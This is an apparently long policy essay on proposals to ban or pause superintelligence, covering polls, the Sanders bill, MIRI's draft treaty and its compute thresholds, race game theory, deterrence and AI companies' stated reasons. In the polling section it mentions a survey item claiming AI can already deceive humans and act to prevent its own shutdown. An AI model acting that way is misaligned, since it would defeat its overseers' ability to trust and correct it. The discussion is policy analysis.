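The institute did not say who would decide that scientists agree. A government could ask its national academy, set up an international panel like the one that reviews climate research, or survey researchers. Each method requires choosing which scientists to include. Researchers at AI companies know the most advanced systems best, but many would profit from a favourable verdict. Excluding them would lose much of the expertise, while including them would let a company influence the result through hiring.

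The condition also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. A researcher might accept that a safe method exists and still not agree, because she doubts that a company racing its competitors would use it. Requiring only "broad" agreement makes the condition slightly easier to meet, since a few holdouts couldn't block it. But experts' estimates of the danger vary so widely that they are far from even broad agreement.

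They would also need to agree on what they were certifying. The Statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's release uses "most". A system that surpassed everyone at science and programming but not at comforting a child might meet the second definition but not the first. Some critics think the word "superintelligence" is too vague for any law.

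Two American legislators avoided the question of certification by proposing a ban without the conditions. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders unveiled later that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill also contains a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI, which would end once a new federal regulator had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone could check whether the regulator had done this, but it would be much weaker evidence of safety than a scientific consensus, because an agency can publish rules without knowing whether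 they work. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both the Senate and House versions were still in committee in November 2026.

### What would count as public buy-in?

A legislature could measure public support with a referendum, an ordinary vote or a series of polls, and these might produce different results. It would also have to decide whose support matters. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya, but the institute surveyed only Americans.

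Public opinion can also change under pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would get angry and not let them build it. The second condition would give every AI company a reason to run such a campaign.

The public buy-in condition would still let the public refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to obey its operators, but they have no special authority over whether people should give up their jobs or hand important decisions to machines.

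One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met such criteria, and mentioned fire, the printing press and television. The question is fair, although panic among a loud minority does not prove that most people were opposed. Most of those technologies spread because people bought them one at a time. A person who disliked television could decline to own one, but nobody could opt out of living in a world with a superintelligence.

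### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement along with a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until there was proof that people could control it safely, or never built. Only 5% supported what the institute calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

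Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows that the 64% combines two groups. Of those surveyed, 30% said superintelligence should never be developed, and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. So about a third of Americans chose something close to the Statement's position, and almost as many wanted a permanent ban.

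The 5% are people who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts 16% in favour of continued development under current conditions, because it also counts those who would leave the matter to normal business processes. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people who were unsure.

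Respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI, which said that it could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description was not one-sided, since it mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks". But many people must have met the idea of a sudden leap for the first time in the questionnaire, so their answers show how they reacted to it rather than a view they already held.

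The survey also found that 72% of those who scored highest on a test about current AI wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. Taking this as evidence that knowledge makes people more cautious is partly circular. The test counted as correct the claims that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, which gave people already alarmed about AI an advantage. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

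In later polls, most Americans oppose building superintelligence when asked about it directly, as in the survey described by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, or when the question describes the Sanders bill, as in a poll reported by Common Dreams. Far fewer choose to stop when a milder option is available, as it was in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, agrees only loosely with the institute's survey because its question was about slowing AI development in general.

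| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% yes |
| AI Policy Institute | Same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Early September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
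| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Late September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Which of four options on the pace of AI comes closest to your view? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |

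The AI Policy Institute's two results are the most useful because they come from the same people. Four in five voters wanted companies to hold back until they could show control, yet only one in five preferred a ban to mandatory standards. These answers are compatible, because the ban in the second question would have covered every system stronger than today's, far more than superintelligence, and a duty to show control first is itself a kind of safety standard. Americans would probably like the Statement better as a safety requirement, which is how Russell describes it, than under the headline of the institute's newsletter. Responses in the same poll also depended heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data centre without AI rules to one with mandatory safeguards.

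Small changes in the tone of a poll question also affect the results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, while the polling company YouGov had found 58 to 61%. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap.

Poll results vary even more on questions about the danger itself. In October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the same month, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.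 Many people evidently think a disaster is possible without thinking it likely, and the Statement was written for people with roughly that view.

That majority predates the incidents of 2026. Reuters/Ipsos found about the same 62% in August 2025, and in May 2023 Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that nearly the same share believed AI could threaten civilisation.

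The 2025 survey gives a rough idea of whether the second condition could ever be met. If scientists reached a consensus, the 34% who were waiting for confirmation would presumably accept it, and with the 16% who already favoured development they would make up half the public. Another 16%, whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, could raise support to about two thirds. The 30% who said never would still be opposed. On these numbers, the second condition is hard to meet but not impossible, and it depends heavily on the first. Nobody has said whether two thirds would count as "strong", and both sides would have an interest in the answer by the time it mattered.

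### Would a ban concentrate too much power?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected to the Statement soon after it appeared. As Mowshowitz reports it, Ball argued that a ban in one country would achieve little, because someone elsewhere would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible. An effective ban would therefore need worldwide coordination, and a body able to stop everyone on Earth from building it would hold almost unchecked power. Ball thinks that would be worse than no ban. He added that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

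Mowshowitz answers that Ball's own position is equally unpleasant. If the only choices are a global authority and no ban, rejecting the authority means accepting superintelligence shortly after somebody can build it, and few people would want to sign a statement accepting that either. He doubts that these are the only choices. He also thinks people can publicly oppose superintelligence before anyone has worked out how to enforce a ban, and that doing so makes a good design more likely. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement on similar grounds. Tegmark compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before they had defined "child" or "labour".

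Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. This difference matters because an inspector can see a child at a loom but can't see how intelligent a program is. Mowshowitz was not convinced that it mattered. He is right that a statement of aims need not include a plan, but he does not describe a third option himself, so he leaves Ball's worry about enforcement unanswered.

Ball also surprised the Statement's supporters by writing that he would have kept quiet if they had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" clause troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Kokotajlo had assumed that the clause was meant to win over people like Ball. Ball's preference makes some sense, since a permanent ban needs an authority that can refuse, while a conditional ban also needs an authority that decides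 who may eventually build superintelligence and on what terms.

The Sanders bill suggests that the difference is smaller than Ball thought. Its ban is permanent, yet its new department would still monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also counts against Mowshowitz's expectation that no reasonable version of the policy would much affect AI development for several years. According to Landes, its temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level that leading models passed some time ago. Congress could ban superintelligence without the pause, but the first serious attempt at legislation combined the two.

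How much power enforcement would require depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. If it takes enormous data centres, inspectors could watch a limited number of sites, but states would have to trust one another's inspectors. If a small group could build it with ordinary computers, only something close to total surveillance would work, and Ball's fear would be justified. In either case, his comparison omits that building superintelligence could concentrate power too. A company or government with an obedient superintelligence might be harder to restrain than any inspectorate. In the institute's survey, 65% of respondents called this concentration of power a good reason not to build one.

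## A draft treaty against superintelligence and whether states would keep it

People can sign a statement against superintelligence without saying who would check that everybody had stopped. The most detailed answer so far is a draft treaty that four researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers admit that no government is ready to sign it, but the draft contains numbers, deadlines and penalties, so readers can judge how much power enforcement would take.

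### What the draft forbids and what it allows

Every member state would promise not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone within its borders build it. Nobody knows which step would be the last before superintelligence, so members would also give up work that leads towards it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but no one can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training instead.

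| Calculation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

The last row is there because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so nobody could recall them, but governments could still try to stop people from making them much better.

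The treaty's main limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The temporary pause in the Sanders bill would start at ten times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows where the danger begins. Companies could keep running their existing models. Developers of specialised systems, such as self-driving cars or medical software, could get exemptions to exceed the limit.

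A new Coalition Technical Body would administer the rules under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

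### Finding the chips

Thresholds work only if inspectors can tell how much computing is being done. Training a leading AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which the draft counts in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

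Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, while inspectors would check that nobody used them to train a banned model. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow cables between the chips would leave a chatbot working but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If these measures gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

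New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty's inspectors would therefore have the least power over the two countries best able to cheat. Each country would still have its satellites and spies, as well as whistleblowers, to whom members would offer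 asylum, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious.

### How long sixteen chips would take

Anyone could own 16 H100s without registering them. The time these chips would need to reach the banned training size can be estimated with two assumptions. The first is that the owner uses 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format in which one H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. The second is that the chips average half their maximum speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

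16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2 years

A two-year run is slow enough to deter most people, but the same cluster would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week and the limit on further training of an existing model in about 73 days. The 16-chip rule therefore protects the main ban reasonably well, but someone with half a million dollars could break the limit on further training without being detected.

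The two-year figure also assumes that training methods stay the same, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, and at that rate a fixed threshold would soon stop working.

| Years from now | Calculation needed to match today's 10^24 FLOP model | Time on 16 H100s |
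|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 days |

A few months later, the figure would drop below 10^22 FLOP, and developers could train such a model without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

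The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead stop the algorithms from improving. Their research ban covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and could place auditors inside some organisations.

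The treaty relies heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify. The number of people to watch may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments have also restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default. But AI research is harder to control, because a programmer can test a better algorithm on a few chips, whereas building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium as well as a design. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might be hard to find.

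The draft is also becoming outdated. It lets existing models keep running because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research, but AI now writes most of the software at Anthropic. If a model can do research that the treaty bans people from doing, inspectors have to monitor what models do as well as what companies train, and Scher and colleagues warn that this might become impossible.

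### States that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

Non-members would lose access to AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Companies in those countries could still rent supervised chips in member states, but a government that wanted its own AI hardware would have to join. If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could hack or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

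A member could leave with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters, and it would remain a possible target after leaving.

### When stopping beats racing

Many critics think states would never sign. They argue that if a rival stops, a state can win supremacy by racing, and if the rival races, a state that stops will fall behind. Each therefore races whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar case against the Statement on Superintelligence. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

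Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that the outcome depends on how bad states think losing control would be. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement.

The model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, which each choose once between racing and pausing. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it builds superintelligence safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins has none. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely, so pausing in this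 model doesn't mean giving it up.

If the rival has paused, stopping beats racing when:

*C* > (*W* ÷ *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

Here *r* is the risk a racer takes, *L* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, even a slight lead is decisive.

Take two evenly matched states, so that *L* is 0.5, and let *W* = 1, *r* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and its expected payoff is:

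0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

If *C* is 1, this comes to 0.57, so the state races. If *C* is 2, meaning that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, it comes to 0.45, and the state does better to pause. Pausing becomes the better choice once *C* rises above about 1.6.

| Cost of losing control | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.57 | Pause 0.06, race 0.28 | Both race |
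| *C* = 2 | Pause 0.50, race 0.45 | Pause −0.06, race 0.13 | Both pause or both race |
| *C* = 10 | Pause 0.50, race −0.53 | Pause −1.04, race −1.08 | Both pause |

When *C* is 2, each state wants to pause if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race. Inspections could lead both to pause, because they let each side see that the other has stopped. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if *C* were above about 8.9.

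The outcome also depends on how likely leaders think disaster is. If they thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, a state would join a paused rival only if *C* exceeded about 2.9, and at *C* = 2 both would race. A lead can also cause both to race. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. At *C* = 2 the Laggard would then race even against a paused Frontrunner, because it would have little to lose, and the Frontrunner would race in response.

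The result depends most on the assumption that a pause removes all danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how hard alignment is, a state could pause for years and still lose control of what it built. The model also treats each country as a single rational actor that makes one decision and knows how dangerous superintelligence is. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments have elections to win, and they expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause. The model also sets no limit on *C*, so anyone who thinks of losing control as human extinction can choose an enormous number, and the case for stopping then follows almost automatically. The paper shows that self-interest alone doesn't force states to race, but it can't establish which value of *C* governments believe in.

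Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, citing polls, open letters, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The evidence about governments is mixed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, but Scher and colleagues regard talks and hotlines as the start of a long path to a treaty.

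### Hiding, moving, watching and waiting

A government could sign the treaty and train AI in secret. Scher and colleagues argue that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect fewer than 100 to be hard to find. But 100 H100s could reach the banned training size in 117 days, so the treaty could not reliably prevent small breaches. It relies instead on the margin between the legal limit and the level where Scher and colleagues expect real danger. The same 100 chips would need about 32 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, though this is reassuring only while the research ban holds.

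Developers might also move to a country outside the treaty. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it "underground or offshore". He also points out that states have drawn red lines around human cloning and around biological and chemical weapons. A company that moved would have to get its chips past export controls or find a new source, of which there are few today. This is a good answer to the relocation worry for now, but China is already building its own chip industry. If a non-member learned to make advanced chips, the coalition would have to choose between tolerating its AI work and attacking it.

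The treaty has no end date, so it could also leave the world with permanent surveillance. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and strong controls on misuse are in place, but they leave the exact terms open. Since the Council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force even if the other thought them unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would watch only chips and a limited group of researchers, and that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and between one and ten people to control it. This comparison favors the treaty only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. If it is a century away, people would live under surveillance for decades and get little protection in return.

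Finally, a halt would mean giving up the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with the losses to industry and investors, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They would reduce the loss of benefits by allowing specialised research and continued use of existing models. This would permit a successor to AlphaFold, but not a general system that made discoveries across all the sciences.

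This objection also affects the game-theory paper, because its model includes no loss from waiting. If delay cut the value of a mutual pause from 0.5 to 0.4, evenly matched states facing a 15% risk would race when *C* was below about 2.4, instead of 1.6, so states that put *C* at 2 would race.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could hold one another back without signing an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning. A state that built superintelligence would either control it and be able to threaten its rivals,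 or lose control and endanger everyone. Its rivals would suffer either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expected sabotage might never start.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence would slow AI development. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is fairly likely.

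Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, and Delaney points out that the United States could enlarge its training runs little by little without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. He also gives the counterargument that vague threats can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, and the uncertainty makes it more careful.

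A more serious problem is that deterrence works best when AI projects are easy to sabotage. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider that situation dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM may therefore want to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also help criminals steal a dangerous model.

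In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the plan against its critics, arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and it would be safer to agree on rules beforehand. The MIRI draft provides such rules by allowing sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, setting thresholds for when a state has gone too far, and giving inspectors the job of checking. Delaney likewise thinks deterrence would need verification to last, since each side would otherwise fear that the other had a secret project and be tempted to start its own.

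### START I and North Korea

In the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads, which required each to retire more than 4,000. They told each other where their weapons were, shared data from missile tests and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Russia took over the Soviet obligations, and the treaty remained in force until 2009. It helped that missiles are large and easy to count. Cheating also offered little reward, because a few hidden warheads would hardly have mattered against an opponent with thousands.

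North Korea broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Intelligence from other countries pointed to undeclared plutonium production, and the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme. Other governments had known about the cheating for years, but none was willing to accept the consequences of ending it by force.

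Most people still count the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success, even though some states acquired nuclear weapons despite it, because fewer states have them than might have otherwise. A superintelligence treaty could not survive even one such failure if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. START I is also a less encouraging precedent than it first appears, because a secret AI project offers the cheater a chance of complete victory that a few hidden warheads would not.

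North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons. To prevent a similar breakout, the draft would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters and would threaten force if it refused. A coalition might be able to enforce this against a small country. It could not bomb data centres in the United States or China without risking nuclear war, so the treaty would last only as long as both governments feared losing control of a superintelligence more than they feared each other.

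## Why AI companies aim at superintelligence and why some now ask to slow down

Any halt would have to stop companies whose leaders have publicly explained why they want to continue. Sam Altman gave OpenAI's reasons in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave his in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). During 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both supported slowing down, but their companies are still building stronger systems.

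### What the companies promise

| Company | Promise | How people would keep control | Definition of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, and much faster science | Solve alignment, then spread access widely | None |
| Meta | A personal superintelligence that helps each user pursue their own goals | Work on the risks, and take care over which models to publish | None |
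| Microsoft | AI companions, expert medical diagnosis and cheap clean energy | Build systems for particular fields, with limited freedom to act alone | AI far beyond human performance at all tasks, though Microsoft wants a "humanist" kind |

Altman expects the change to feel ordinary to people living through it. In the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes, while AI may do a decade's research in a year. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and thinks a much richer society could afford new policies to respond. He wants to solve alignment before making superintelligence widely available, which is a sensible order, but he gives no test for when alignment is solved. He also sets a very demanding standard for it, which is that AI should act on what people collectively want over the long term. A company could build a perfectly obedient system without knowing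 what that is. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to persuade readers everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

Zuckerberg is more concerned with who controls superintelligence. He accuses unnamed rivals of wanting AI to do all valuable work while humanity lives on "a dole of its output", and offers everyone a superintelligence of their own instead. He barely considers a system that nobody can control. He does concede that Meta must be careful about which models it open-sources, or publishes for anyone to download and alter. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. The caution is reasonable, since nobody can recall a published model. But it weakens his promise of personal power, because if Meta keeps the model, people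 can use their personal superintelligence only on Meta's terms.

Suleyman is the most candid of the three about control. He writes that superintelligence would keep improving, so people would have to keep containing and aligning it forever, and that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee its safety. He proposes building "humanist superintelligence" instead, a series of systems for particular fields. His main example is a Microsoft program that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20%, by his account, for the best human doctors. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

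A diagnostic program is a narrow system like AlphaFold, however well it performs. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave it legal, and MIRI's draft treaty would let its developers apply for an exemption. Much of what Suleyman calls superintelligence is therefore compatible with a ban on superintelligence. His AI companion is harder to classify, because a program that teaches its users, plans their days and carries out tasks for them is not confined to one field.

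### Do the benefits require superintelligence?

The companies argue that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, that somebody will build it anyway, and that releasing AI gradually teaches people how to make it safe.

Amodei gives the most personal version of the argument from benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

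The benefits may not depend on superintelligence. Suleyman thinks his limited systems could deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would give up few benefits. Altman's hopes are harder to meet with narrow tools, because he relies on AI that speeds up AI research and so speeds up everything else. Amodei worries most about that same process, recursive self-improvement. The biggest promised benefits and the biggest feared risks therefore come from the same ability, and nobody has shown how much of the benefit is available without it.

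Altman also writes that abundant intelligence and energy could give people almost anything else, given "good governance". The condition matters because a cure that most patients can't afford would do little to justify the risk of pursuing superintelligence.

### If one company stops

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei calling humanity's transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". If someone is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for a careful company to do it.

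This argument is fairly persuasive as advice to a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would go to its competitors, and so would many of its researchers. Superintelligence might arrive slightly later, from a company that cared less about safety. But the argument does not work against a halt that binds everyone, because the competitors would have to stop too. It also assumes that the outcome depends on how much the developer cares about safety, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

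Amodei gives a fuller case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise about safety. This concession means that competition alone does not justify building, and that his whole case depends on his confidence about alignment.

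The number of possible builders also matters. Amodei writes of "a sizable number" of actors able to build powerful AI. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, sees only two American companies at the front, Anthropic and OpenAI, and doubts that others will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a developer outside the United States and China would need a couple of years, which also suggests that there are few possible builders.

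Until 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped how large a model it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman called that "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size, and he announced his superintelligence team soon after the restriction ended. Microsoft had OpenAI's models to sell in the meantime, so it gave up less than a company would under a real halt. Still, the contract contained a compute threshold of the kind MIRI wants in a treaty, and it held back a company that had the money and the desire to go further.

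Amodei also defends taking part as a "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in it. He admits that this effect is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore makes others race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed. Nobody can measure how much faster or safer AI has become because Anthropic exists, and Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in concluding that its participation does more good than harm.

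### Learning from gradual release

Altman thinks that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that a resilient society will make mistakes, learn and adapt. Amodei offers some support for this view, arguing that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, and calls today's models a "gold mine" for researchers.

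A pause in training might also lead to a jump in AI abilities. If factories kept making chips during the pause, the first company to resume could use far more of them than before. Steady progress would avoid that jump. This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training, but a halt could limit the supply of chips too.

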